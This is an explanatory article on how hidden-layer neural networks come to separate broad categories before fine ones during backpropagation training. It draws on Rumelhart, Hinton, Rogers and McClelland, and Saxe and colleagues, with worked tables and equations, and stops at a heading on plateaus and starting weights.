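# How hidden-layer neural networks learn differentiated internal representations during error-driven training

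## What are hidden representations, and what does it mean for them to differentiate?

An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activity, and each connection has a strength called its weight. Input units take their activity from the data, such as the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word, and output units give the network's answer. Most networks also have layers of hidden units between the two. Training examples supply values for the inputs and desired values for the outputs, but none for the hidden units. A hidden unit's activity depends on the weights, which training sets. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe hidden units as ones whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task".

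A network's internal representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces across the hidden layer. At the start of training, with small random weights, nearly every input produces nearly the same pattern. The patterns move apart during training, and where the data fall into groups within groups, the broad groups usually separate before the fine ones. In *Semantic Cognition*, the psychologists Rogers and McClelland (2003) call this progressive differentiation. They studied it because children's concepts seem to develop in the same order.

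### Learning from output errors

The simplest network of this kind has one set of weights from the inputs to the hidden units and another from the hidden units to the outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies each input's activity by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a smooth S-shaped function f, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output units then do the same with the hidden activities. The error E is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, over all output units and training examples.

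Training lowers E in small steps. For each weight, the procedure works out how E would change if the weight were slightly larger, then moves the weight a little in whichever direction reduces E. This is easy for a weight into an output unit, because the examples supply a desired activity there. A hidden unit has no desired activity. Backpropagation gets round the difficulty by passing the output errors backwards through the same connections that carried activity forwards, so that a hidden unit's error is a weighted sum of the errors at the outputs it feeds. For the weight from input i to hidden unit h, one step is:

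Δw_hi = ε · x_i · f′(n_h) · Σ_o (w_oh · δ_o)

Here x_i is the activity of input i, n_h is the summed input to the hidden unit, and f′(n_h) is the slope of the S-shaped function f at n_h. The weight from the hidden unit to output unit o is w_oh. The error signal at that output, δ_o, is the desired activity minus the actual activity, multiplied by the slope of f at the output unit's summed input. The learning rate ε keeps each step small, so training takes hundreds or thousands of sweeps through the examples.

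The factor x_i is zero for any input unit that is off, so an example changes only the weights leading out of inputs that are on. The rest of the product depends on the output errors and the weights they pass through. If two inputs start with almost the same hidden pattern, they produce almost the same outputs, so their errors differ only where their target outputs differ. Training pushes both hidden patterns the same way where the targets agree and pushes them apart where the targets conflict.

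The starting weights have to be random as well as small. Two hidden units with identical weights would always receive identical changes, so Rumelhart and colleagues used random starting values to break that symmetry. They credit David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independently finding variants of the learning procedure. They also say that the procedure is not a plausible model of how brains learn, which matters when applying results from these networks to children.

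### A representation is a point in a space

With two hidden units, an internal representation is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on graph paper. With eight, it is a point in an eight-dimensional space. That space can't be drawn, but distance works the same way in it as on paper. Here are invented activities of two hidden units for four items at three moments in training.

| Item | Start | Midway | End |
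|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | (0.52, 0.49) | (0.71, 0.70) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Robin | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.70, 0.69) | (0.9, 0.7) |
| Oak | (0.50, 0.48) | (0.30, 0.31) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Pine | (0.51, 0.52) | (0.29, 0.30) | (0.1, 0.1) |

At the start of training, the points for the two birds and two trees all lie within 0.05 of one another. Midway through, the birds have moved one way and the trees the other, and the gap between a bird and a tree is about 0.57, but the canary and the robin are still in almost the same place. The two birds separate from each other only by the end, as do the two trees.

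A similarity table lists the distance between every pair of items, a small distance meaning a high similarity. (Some researchers enter correlations between the patterns instead.) For the canary and the oak at the end of training, the differences on the two units are 0.6 and 0.8, and the distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. The whole table looks like this:

| | Canary | Robin | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
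| Canary | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Robin | 0.20 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Oak | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Pine | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |

The table has no entries for individual units, so we can use it to compare a network of eight hidden units with one of eight hundred, provided both were given the same items. But it also doesn't show which units, or combinations of units, produce the distances.

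Principal components preserve the directions in which the points differ. The first principal component is the line along which the points spread out most, the second is the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. For the four points at the end of training, the first component is the diagonal on which both units rise together. It carries 98 percent of the variance and puts the birds at one end and the trees at the other. The second carries the other 2 percent and separates the canary from the robin and the oak from the pine. When a network has hundreds of hidden units, readers often see only a plot of the first two or three components. A contrast that looks negligible in such a plot can still decide the network's answer, because large weights in later layers can magnify a small difference.

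Multidimensional scaling uses only the distance table to place points on a flat sheet, so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. With two hidden units the match is exact, though the layout may be rotated or flipped. With eight it is approximate, and some pairs will look nearer or farther apart than they are. Rogers and McClelland use scaling plots to trace each item's path through training, and they also draw cluster trees. A clustering program finds the two closest points, joins them, replaces them with their average, and repeats until one point remains. It always produces a tree, even if the data have no tree structure. Given the starting column of the example, it would pair the canary with the oak and the robin with the pine because of differences that came from random weights.

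### Why hidden units matter

A network that connects inputs directly to outputs has no internal representation, so it can use only the similarities already present in the input coding. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, point out that such networks map similar inputs to similar outputs. This often works, but it fails when similar inputs need different outputs or dissimilar inputs need the same one.

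The standard small example is "exclusive or", in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The patterns (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ on both inputs but need the same output. Each differs on only one input from (0, 1) and from (1, 0), which need the opposite output. No weighting of the two inputs alone can produce the right outputs. Adding a hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on solves the problem, because the output can then be the sum of the inputs minus twice the hidden unit's value. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the extra unit as changing the similarities among the patterns, and they argue that a large enough hidden layer, with the right connections, can support any mapping from input to output. Their argument is about whether suitable weights exist and does not address whether training will find them.

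Their *Nature* paper of the same year showed that it does on one such problem. The network had six inputs, each on or off, and had to detect whether the pattern was symmetrical about its centre. A single input carries no evidence about symmetry, so the problem can't be solved by adding up evidence from each input separately. Rumelhart and colleagues' network learned the task with only two hidden units, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Inputs at mirror positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign to each hidden unit, so in a symmetrical pattern they cancelled and both hidden units stayed off. All eight symmetrical patterns therefore had the same hidden representation, even all-off and all-on, which differ at every input. Switching on a single input in the all-off pattern turned on one of the hidden units, which suppressed the output. After training, the similarity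 between hidden representations depended on the required answer rather than on how alike the inputs looked.

Facts about people or animals allow a still cleaner test, because the experimenter can remove every similarity from the input by giving each item its own unit. All the items are then equally far apart. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. A hidden layer that receives such inputs can instead use distributed representations, where each item is a pattern over all the units and each unit takes part in many patterns. N on-off units can distinguish 2^N items this way, but only N items with a local code. Distributed representations also generalise, because a weight change prompted by one item alters the response to every item with a similar pattern. This is useful only if the right items have similar patterns, and in a 1981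 model Hinton had still chosen the patterns by hand.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used backpropagation to learn hidden representations from two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. Given a person and one of twelve relationships, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to activate the output units for the right people. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and these fed six hidden units, so the network had to represent each person compactly. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps and held out the other four.

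The weights from the 24 people to those six hidden units were partly interpretable. One unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and another tracked the branch of the family. The input coding doesn't contain these features, and no training example includes them. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar patterns, even though the two never share a correct answer. They have the same role in the task, and the later layers could combine that role with the nationality unit to pick out the right individual. The rule that similar outputs lead to similar representations is therefore a good first approximation, but in a network with several hidden layers, the similarity depends on what the later layers can use.

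None of the six units coded a person's sex, although to a human reader it is one of the most obvious facts about the people in a family tree. Hinton's likely explanation is that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman, whoever's aunt she is), so recording the sex of the person in the question would have helped little.

The network got all four held-out facts right in one run and three in another. The test was tiny but harder than it looks. In the training examples, the person in the question had never occurred with the correct answer and had occurred with others, so any method that relied on direct correlations between input and output would have tended towards wrong answers. The network had found the structure that people see in family trees, but Hinton cautioned that he knew of no general theory of how a set of examples ought to generalise.

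### From a stored tree to a learned one

These models were alternatives to an older theory of knowledge. In 1969, the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store what they know about living things in a tree of categories, with links from canary up to bird and from bird up to animal. Each fact is stored at the highest category for which it holds, with singing at canary, flying at bird and skin at animal. This saves space, and it means that anyone who learns that a mahi-mahi is a fish can infer everything stored at fish. The theory also predicts that people take longer to check that a canary has skin than that it can sing, because checking for skin requires climbing two links.

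The first experiments agreed with the prediction. Rogers and McClelland recount that later ones found response times also depend on how typical and how frequent a property is, and that the predicted difference can disappear when experimenters control for these factors. People also confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird, although bird is the nearer category in the tree. More important here, nobody had explained how a learner would acquire the tree or choose which categories to include. Large birds tend not to fly, though many do, and a graded tendency like that is hard to represent in a system where an item either belongs to a category or does not.

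In 1990 David Rumelhart trained a small network on the facts in a tree of this kind. The distances between its hidden patterns came to reflect the hierarchy, although the network stored no category links. Inheritance then works by proximity, because the later weights will give a new item the properties that birds share if its pattern lies near those of the known birds. According to Rogers and McClelland, single hidden units in this network do not stand for nameable properties, which can be recovered only from the whole pattern together with the rest of the network. Hinton's units seem easier to interpret, but Hinton had shrunk every weight slightly after each change to make the weights more interpretable. How easily a single unit can be interpreted may depend a good deal on such choices.

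The two views also differ on how learning happens. In the symbolic view that dominated psychology until the late 1970s, a system either had a rule or category or did not, and it discovered each one all at once. In *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, Rogers and McClelland (2014) contrast this with networks that accumulate knowledge through small changes to shared weights. They note that the deep networks of modern machine learning build on the same ideas.

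Progressive differentiation means that some distances grow before others. In the example of the birds and trees, the distance between the groups grows first, and the distances within each group stay close to zero until later. A neat hierarchy at the end of training does not establish this order, because all the distances could have grown in step from the beginning and produced the same final table.

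The network learns fine distinctions later than broad ones, and this needs explaining because the training procedure contains no instruction to start with broad distinctions and the examples for canary and robin are present from the first sweep. The order of learning also matters in practice. Someone who examines a trained network usually sees only the last column of the table, and has to decide how much the distances in it reflect what the task requires and how much they reflect the order in which the network learned.

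## How did a small network come to separate plants from animals, then birds from fish?

Rogers and McClelland based their answer on a network that Rumelhart had presented in talks in the late 1980s and described in a 1990 book chapter. They rebuilt it with small changes and used it, or enlarged versions of it, throughout their book. The basic version learns 36 properties of eight plants and animals, so anyone can check the explanation against all the training data by hand.

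### The network and its training

The eight items are the pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon, and each has its own input unit. Four more input units represent relations: "isa" for an item's names, "is" for its qualities, "can" for its behaviour and "has" for its parts. Every input combines one item with one relation. Of the 36 output units, 15 are names (from "living thing" down to "canary"), six are qualities, five are behaviours and ten are parts. For canary and "can", the network should switch on the output units for grow, move, fly and sing and keep the other 32 off. The unit for yellow should stay off even though canaries are yellow, because colour belongs under "is".

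The item units feed eight hidden units, which Rogers and McClelland call the representation layer. This layer and the relation units both feed a second hidden layer, which feeds the outputs. The representation layer gets no input from the relation units, so the canary produces the same pattern there whatever the relation, and that pattern has to support answers about the canary's names, colour, behaviour and parts. Rogers and McClelland plot the distances between patterns in this layer.

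An epoch is one pass through the 32 pairs of item and relation in random order, with a small backpropagation step after each pair. The learning rate was 0.1, and the starting weights came from a uniform distribution centred on zero with a variance of 0.9. Each output unit also had a fixed bias of −2, a constant added to its summed input, which holds its activity at about 0.12 when there is no other input. Rogers and McClelland used plain backpropagation, without the weight shrinking Hinton had applied. After 3,500 epochs, or 112,000 steps, every output was within 0.1 of its target.

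### Two groups, then four, then eight items

In Simulation 3.1, Rogers and McClelland stopped the training at intervals, presented each item, and recorded the activity of the eight representation units. After 50 epochs, all the items produced much the same pattern, with activities around 0.5, and a cluster diagram of the patterns was flat and essentially random. By epoch 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but the order within each group made no sense. For example, the diagram put the oak with the rose rather than with the pine. By epoch 150, it grouped the trees, flowers, birds and fish correctly.

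Over about 2,500 epochs, they also tracked the distances between plants and animals, between birds and fish, and between the robin and the canary. Plants and animals separated first, and this separation was largely complete before the birds and fish moved apart. The robin and the canary separated last. The network's answers about the canary improved in the same order. As the animals separated from the plants, it learned that the canary can move. It learned that the canary has wings as the birds separated from the fish, and that it can sing as the canary separated from the robin.

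A scaling plot shows the same pattern by tracing each item's path through ten snapshots from the first 1,500 epochs. The paths of all eight items start close together in the middle, then split into two bundles, then four, and finally eight separate paths. If all the distances had grown in proportion, each item would have moved in a straight line from the middle to its final place.

The cluster trees can mislead in two ways. First, a tree can seem to display knowledge the network can't yet use. The tree was already correct at epoch 150, but it took until epoch 1,500 for every correct output to exceed 0.6, and another 2,000 epochs to reach full accuracy. A tree records which distances are smaller than others, and a difference can be large enough to shape the tree while it is still too small for the later layers to use. Second, a tree can't show groupings that cut across its branches, such as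 color. In these data, the rose, robin and salmon are red, and the daisy, canary and sunfish are yellow. McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe later warned in *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy* against taking hierarchical cluster plots at face value for similar reasons.

### Why the items do not move in straight lines

The groups form because items with similar properties get similar weight changes. The oak shares nine properties with the pine, six with the daisy and three with the salmon (all eight items share those three). While the hidden-layer patterns for all the items are still alike, similar targets produce similar errors, so the weights leaving the oak and pine units move in similar directions. The weights leaving the salmon unit move in a different direction, and the daisy's weights move more like the trees' than like the salmon's.

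But this doesn't explain why the separation happens in stages. The network's representations of birds and fish hardly separate early in training, even though their targets differ from the first epoch. We might expect them to separate from the start, only more slowly than those of plants and animals. Rogers and McClelland give two reasons for the delay.

One reason the network is slow to separate birds from fish is that some weight changes cancel. Suppose all four animals still have the same pattern in the representation layer. A change to the forward weights (those leading from this layer towards the outputs) that raises "can move" for the canary also raises it for the robin, the sunfish and the salmon. This is right for all four, so the changes add up. A change that raises "can fly" for the canary also raises it for the salmon, where it is wrong, and the next presentation of the salmon reverses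 it. The network therefore learns what the animals share while making almost no progress on what distinguishes them.

Items with identical patterns must have identical outputs, and the squared error is smallest when that output equals the average of their targets. The table gives this average for five properties of the canary, assuming the items still grouped with it have exactly the same pattern.

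| Property of the canary | All eight items alike | Animals separate from plants | Birds separate from fish | Canary separate from robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has wings | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Is yellow | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Can sing | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

These are ideal values calculated from the training data. In a real run, the patterns are never quite identical and the outputs don't have time to reach these values exactly. Still, the table shows what each separation makes possible. For example, while the birds and fish share the same pattern, the network's best possible output for whether a canary has wings is one half.

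But a value of one half leaves a large error, because the wings unit's output is too low for the canary and too high for the salmon. Why doesn't that error separate the two patterns immediately?

Early in training, the error only weakly pushes the canary's pattern away from the salmon's, because it has to travel back through the forward weights. The weights leading to the wings unit have no useful organisation yet, since the changes that would have organised them have been cancelling out. Moving the two patterns apart would therefore do little to correct the output. Rogers and McClelland write that error travels back "much more strongly through weights that are already structured to perform useful forward-mappings".

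The researchers checked this by measuring the error signals that reached the representation layer when the canary was the input. While plants and animals were separating, properties like "can move" sent back a much stronger signal than "can fly" or "can sing". The signal from "can move" faded later, once that output was correct.

Each set of weights depends on the other. The forward weights can't learn to distinguish birds from fish until the two groups have different patterns, and the error pushes those patterns apart only weakly until the forward weights can use a difference between them. But the weak pushes from all the properties that distinguish birds from fish act in the same direction, and over many epochs they add up to a slight difference. As the forward weights begin to use this difference, the error passed back grows stronger and widens it, so the separation starts slowly and then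 speeds up. Plants and animals separate first in this way, and then the same process separates groups within the animals and within the plants.

### Wings before yellow

How common a property is does not fully explain when the network learned it. The network first learned "can move", which is true of four items, then "has wings", which is true of two, and then "can sing", which is true only of the canary. But it learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow, even though three items are yellow and only two have wings. It learned "is yellow" at about the same pace as "can sing".

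The table of averages shows why. Once the birds have a pattern of their own, "has wings" is right for everything with that pattern, but "is yellow" is still wrong half the time because the robin is red. The network can't master "is yellow" until it separates the robin from the canary. Rogers and McClelland report that the higher frequency of yellow slightly raised the activity of the yellow unit within a stage, but didn't lead the network to master the property at an earlier stage.

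The two items with wings also have feathers, can fly and are called "bird", while the fish have none of these four properties. This tendency of a whole set of properties to occur together across items is called coherent covariation. The network has to separate the birds from the fish to learn any of the four properties, so progress on one helps with the others. Yellow isn't part of such a set, because it occurs with flying in one item, with swimming in another and with petals in a third.

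Comparing two properties in one small dataset provides only weak evidence, but Rogers and McClelland ran a cleaner test later in the book. They made up 16 items and 24 properties, with each property true of exactly four items. Half of the properties were coherent, meaning that they came in sets of three that always occurred together. The researchers scattered the other half at random across the items. Since every property was equally frequent, a network that responded only to frequency would have learned both kinds at the same rate. Averaged over five runs, the network learned the coherent properties far sooner. It also grouped the items by their coherent properties, although four items shared each scattered property too.

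A variation on this test added pairs of properties that always occurred together but had no consistent relation to anything else. The network learned the paired properties sooner than the scattered ones, but much later than the coherent ones. A perfect correlation between two properties therefore speeds learning somewhat, and belonging to a larger set of correlated properties speeds it much more.

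The network first learned the three properties that are true of all eight items (can grow, is living, and the name "living thing"), because no item contradicts them and cancels the weight changes. But these properties had almost no influence on the distances between items. Their targets are the same for every item, so their errors push all eight patterns in nearly the same direction, and only until the errors disappear early in training. The distances in the trained network therefore give no sign that it learned that living things grow, although it gives that answer for every item.

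### Predicting the order from the data

If coherent covariation controls the order of learning, we should be able to predict the order from the training data without running the network. Rogers and McClelland tried this with the covariances between properties. Two properties have a positive covariance if they tend to occur in the same items, a negative covariance if each tends to occur where the other is absent, and a covariance near zero if they are unrelated. The covariances of the 36 properties form a 36-by-36 table.

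An eigenvector of this table is a list of 36 numbers, one per property, whose direction doesn't change when it is multiplied by the table. The first eigenvector is the single list that best summarises the table, because the product of its entries for any two properties is as close as possible to their covariance. "Can move" has a large positive entry and "has roots" a large negative one, so their product is large and negative, matching the negative covariance of two properties that never occur together. The second eigenvector is the best summary of what remains after these products are subtracted from the table, and so on.

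Each eigenvector of the training data corresponded to a recognisable contrast among the items. Applying these contrasts directly to the data gives a rough idea of how much of the variation in properties each one accounts for.

| Eigenvector | Main contrast | Approximate share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plants and animals | 43% |
| 2 | Birds and fish | 20% |
| 3 | Trees and flowers | 19% |
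| 4 | Red and yellow items | 9% |
| 5 to 7 | Members of close pairs, such as pine and oak | 9% together |

There is no eighth contrast, because eight items allow only seven independent ones. The order of the contrasts matches the simulation, in which the network separated plants from animals first. The bird–fish and tree–flower contrasts have almost equal shares, and both separations had appeared in the cluster tree by epoch 150. The colours come next and help distinguish the robin from the canary and the rose from the daisy. "Can grow" has no weight in any of these contrasts because it doesn't vary across the items, so it can't covary with anything.

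Plants and animals separate first even though fewer properties divide them exactly. Only five do (the names "plant" and "animal", moving, skin and roots), while eight divide the birds from the fish. The broader contrast is stronger for two reasons: it involves all eight items rather than four, and the properties of birds and fish also contribute to it, because no plant has wings or gills.

The network separates these groups even when the experimenters don't supply names such as "bird", "animal" and "plant" as outputs. The names do contribute, but deleting all 15 from the training data leaves the share for plants and animals at 44 percent and the share for birds and fish at 21 percent, almost the same as before. The network also grouped the made-up items in the test of coherence, which had no names at all.

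This analysis also implies that a network does not learn a category earlier just because it is broad. Rogers and McClelland expect a network to be slow to separate toys from tools because neither of these broad classes has a large set of properties that reliably occur together. The network could well learn a narrower category with more coherent properties first.

### What the explanation leaves unproved

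Rogers and McClelland compared the eigenvectors with the order of learning by eye and found that they agreed. They give a good reason to expect this, because the same patterns of covariation drive the weight changes. Near the end of the book, they also claim that the strength of each pattern determines when the network learns it, but they don't derive this claim. We can't use their argument to predict how much longer the network should take to learn a contrast half as strong, or how abrupt each separation should be.

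The argument also depends on the starting weights. *Semantics Without Categorization*, a later chapter by Rogers and McClelland, lists very small random starting weights among its theory's assumptions, because such weights make all inputs produce similar patterns. The cancellation depends on this similarity. If the canary and the salmon started with very different patterns, a weight change for one would have little effect on the other, leaving much less to cancel. The verbal account doesn't specify how small the weights must be. The distribution in Simulation 3.1, taken literally, allows starting weights of up to about 1.6 in either direction, which isn't very small.

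The network's layout also affects learning. Rogers and McClelland tried a version with a single hidden layer that received both the items and the relations. It learned faster and still separated broad groups before fine ones, but this pattern was much weaker. They admit that the reason isn't fully clear, but suggest that some hidden units came to specialise in certain relations, so that errors about an item's parts and errors about its behaviour no longer changed the same weights. This can't happen in the original layout's representation layer, which receives no information about the relation. If they are right, the course of learning depends both on the covariances in the data and on whether the network brings all the information about an item together in one place.

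The training facts were also hierarchical by design, because they came from Collins and Quillian's tree. Rogers and McClelland describe the same order of learning in a larger version with 21 items, including five mammals and some atypical cases such as a penguin, which has wings but can't fly. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to eight items that fit neatly into categories. But the experimenters still chose the properties, and the domain is one that people already think of as a hierarchy.

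The largest gap was mathematical. Nearly a decade after the book, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, wrote that the theoretical basis of this behaviour "remains elusive", although McClelland had helped to write the verbal account. They asked which features of the training data drive the stages, and whether a network needs nonlinear units, such as those with the S-shaped function, to detect them. The second question is pressing because the book attributes the stages to "high-order" covariation, which might suggest that the network must detect more than the relations between pairs of properties. But the covariance table contains only pairs, and the eigenvectors still recovered the whole sequence of contrasts from it, because a large set of properties that occur together appears there as many positive covariances.

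This suggested that a much simpler network might show the same stages. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compares the book's plot of eight forking paths with one calculated from an exact solution for a network with only linear units. The paths fork in much the same way in both plots.

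## Why are broad distinctions learned before fine ones?

Saxe and colleagues found an exact answer by taking the S-shaped function out of the network. In the resulting deep linear network, each hidden unit passes on its summed input unchanged. The network multiplies the input by one table of weights, W₁, to get the hidden pattern, then multiplies that by a second table, W₂, to get the output. The product W₂W₁ is also a table of weights from inputs to outputs, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, and the network can't solve exclusive or. It can still store the properties of plants and animals if each item has its own input unit. Its output is linear in its input, but its learning is not linear in time because W₁ and W₂ have to change together.

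### Learning from averages

Take an item with input x, hidden pattern h, desired output y and actual output ŷ. Backpropagation changes the two tables of weights by

ΔW₁ = λ · W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

ΔW₂ = λ · (y − ŷ)hᵀ

where λ is the learning rate and ᵀ marks a table or list with its rows and columns swapped. This is the ordinary rule without the slopes of the S-shaped function. If λ is small, the weights barely move during one epoch, so we can add up the changes from all P examples as if the weights had stayed put. Treating time as continuous then gives

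τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_x)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_x)W₁ᵀ

The input–output matrix Σ_yx is the average of yxᵀ over the examples and measures how strongly each property goes with each input unit. Σ_x does the same for pairs of input units. The constant τ = 1/(Pλ) sets the unit of time. The equations use no other information about the training data, so a linear network can respond only to relations between pairs of units, and any stages in its learning can't depend on higher-order patterns.

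The averaging also captures the cancellation in Rogers and McClelland's verbal account, because opposing changes for different items enter the same sum.

When every item has its own input unit and appears equally often, Σ_yx is the table of properties divided by P, and Σ_x is the identity matrix divided by P. Moving the factor 1/P into the time constant makes τ equal to 1/λ, or 100 epochs for a learning rate of 0.01. The bracket in both equations is then the true table of properties minus the network's current outputs.

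### Four items and their modes

Four items and seven properties are enough to work through the whole theory by hand. Saxe and colleagues used this pattern, with different scaling, in one of their simulations.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
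| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition writes any such table exactly as a sum of modes. Each mode has a list of numbers for the items, v, a list of numbers for the properties, u, and a strength, s, called its singular value. The mode's contribution to a cell of the table is the product of s, the item's entry in v and the property's entry in u. Treated as vectors, the item lists all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the property lists.

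We can find the singular values here by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties. It shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each item in the other kingdom. For each contrast, we start with the canary's three properties, add the number it shares with each item on its side, and subtract the number it shares with each item on the other side. The singular value is the square root of the total. When all four items are on the same side, the total is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, which gives 2.65. For animals against plants, it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, which gives 1.73. For the canary against the salmon, it is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives 1.

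| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Main properties | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | grow | 2.65 |
| Animal–plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | move against roots | 1.73 |
| Bird–fish | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | fly against swim | 1 |
| Tree–flower | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | bark against petals | 1 |

Rogers and McClelland's eigenvectors would pick out the same three contrasts from this table, without the all-items mode.

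As in their data, the narrower properties also strengthen the broad contrast. "Fly" and "swim" each have an entry of 0.29 in the animal–plant mode, compared with 0.58 for "move".

### One equation for each mode

Let c be the strength with which W₁ carries a mode from the inputs to the hidden layer, and d the strength with which W₂ carries it on to the outputs. If each layer starts out carrying the modes separately, without mixing them, the averaged equations break up into one small pair per mode:

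τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

The product a = cd is the strength of the mode in the network's answers, which has to grow from nearly zero to s. Small starting weights make c and d roughly equal, and if they are exactly equal, the pair reduces to a single equation,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

with the solution

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. This is an S-shaped curve in time, even though no unit in the network has an S-shaped response. While a is small, s − a hardly changes, so a grows like money at compound interest, at a rate proportional to s. Growth slows only when a gets close to s.

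The mode reaches half its final strength at (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). Saxe and colleagues also give the time it takes to rise from a small strength ε to within ε of s, which is very nearly

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Learning time depends mostly on the singular value outside the logarithm, so a mode half as strong takes about twice as long to learn, a prediction the verbal account couldn't yield.

The same solution also gives the hidden patterns. Since c and d both equal √a, an item's hidden pattern has one coordinate per mode, h = √a · v. The hidden units may encode a rotated version of these coordinates, but rotation doesn't change the distances between items. The squared distance between the canary and the oak is the strength of the animal–plant mode plus that of the bird–fish mode, and the squared distance between the canary and the salmon is twice the strength of the bird–fish mode.

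The following table shows the course of learning when every mode starts at 0.001. The three middle rows show when the all-items, animal–plant and bird–fish modes, in that order, reach half strength. The tree–flower mode always has the same values as the bird–fish mode.

| Time (in τ) | All-items strength | Animal–plant strength | Bird–fish strength | Distance, canary to oak | Distance, canary to salmon |
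|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.49 | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2.15 | 2.57 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 3.45 | 2.65 | 1.71 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.41 |

At the start of training, the canary is as far from the salmon as from the oak. By 2.15τ, it is 2.6 times as far from the oak as from the salmon. By the end, this ratio has fallen to about 1.2, so the distances show the hierarchy much less sharply than they did midway through training.

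The all-items mode grows fastest, but it adds the same amount to every item's pattern, so it doesn't affect the distances between patterns. "Can grow" behaves similarly in the nonlinear network.

The solution also reproduces the averages that limited the nonlinear network's answers. For "can fly", the canary's output is 0.25 when the network has learned only the all-items mode, 0.5 once it has added the animal–plant mode, and 1 when it has added the bird–fish mode. (The salmon's output also passes through 0.5, a temporary false prediction.)

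In a linear network that starts this way, broad distinctions come first because they grow faster. The network doesn't have to separate animals from plants before it can make progress on birds and fish, as the verbal account might suggest, because the equation for each mode contains only that mode's own strength and singular value. If we delete "move" and "roots" from the table, the bird–fish singular value is still 1, and the canary still separates from the salmon at about 3.5τ. The animal–plant singular value also falls to 1, so all four items separate at once.

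### What the hidden layer contributes

Without a hidden layer, there is one table of weights, and the equation for each mode's strength b is

τ db/dt = s − b

If b starts at zero, the solution is b = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Every mode reaches half strength at 0.69τ, whatever its singular value, because a stronger mode grows faster but has proportionally further to go. At any moment, every output is the same fraction of its target, so every difference between the items' outputs is also that fraction of its final size. Saxe and colleagues measure the time a mode takes to come within 0.001 of full strength. Modes with singular values of 2.65, 1.73 and 1 take 7.9τ, 7.5τ and 6.9τ without a hidden layer, and 3.0τ, 4.3τ and 6.9τ with one.

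The difference arises because c and d each appear as a factor in the other's equation. Rogers and McClelland had described this mutual dependence between layers in words. While c and d are both small, the error changes both slowly, and each increase in one makes the other change faster.

Compound growth turns a modest difference in singular values into a large difference in timing. With the numbers above, the animal–plant mode doubles every 0.20τ and the bird–fish mode every 0.35τ while they are small. Both start at the same strength, but by 2.15τ the animal–plant mode is more than twelve times as strong, although its singular value is only 1.73 times as large. In the network without a hidden layer, the ratio of their strengths never exceeds 1.73.

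The same contrast appears in the individual weights. With no hidden layer and one input unit per item, the weight from "canary" to "fly" changes only when the canary is the input, so learning about the salmon cannot affect it. Saxe and colleagues point out that such a network learns each association independently. With a hidden layer, all the items use the same outgoing weights, so a property shared by several items affects learning more than a property that only one item has.

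Adding more hidden layers strengthens the effect. If a mode passes through L equally strong layers of weights, the same reasoning gives τ da/dt = L·a^(2−2/L)·(s − a), which covers the cases L = 1 and L = 2 above. With three layers of weights and the same starting strength of 0.001, the bird–fish mode is only at about 0.01 when the animal–plant mode is half learned, compared with 0.07 for two layers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), a companion paper on the mathematics, also found that the course of learning changes with depth. According to *The Accuracy Well* (2026), Gissin and colleagues later found that depth substantially reduces the need for very small starting weights.

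### Plateaus and starting weights

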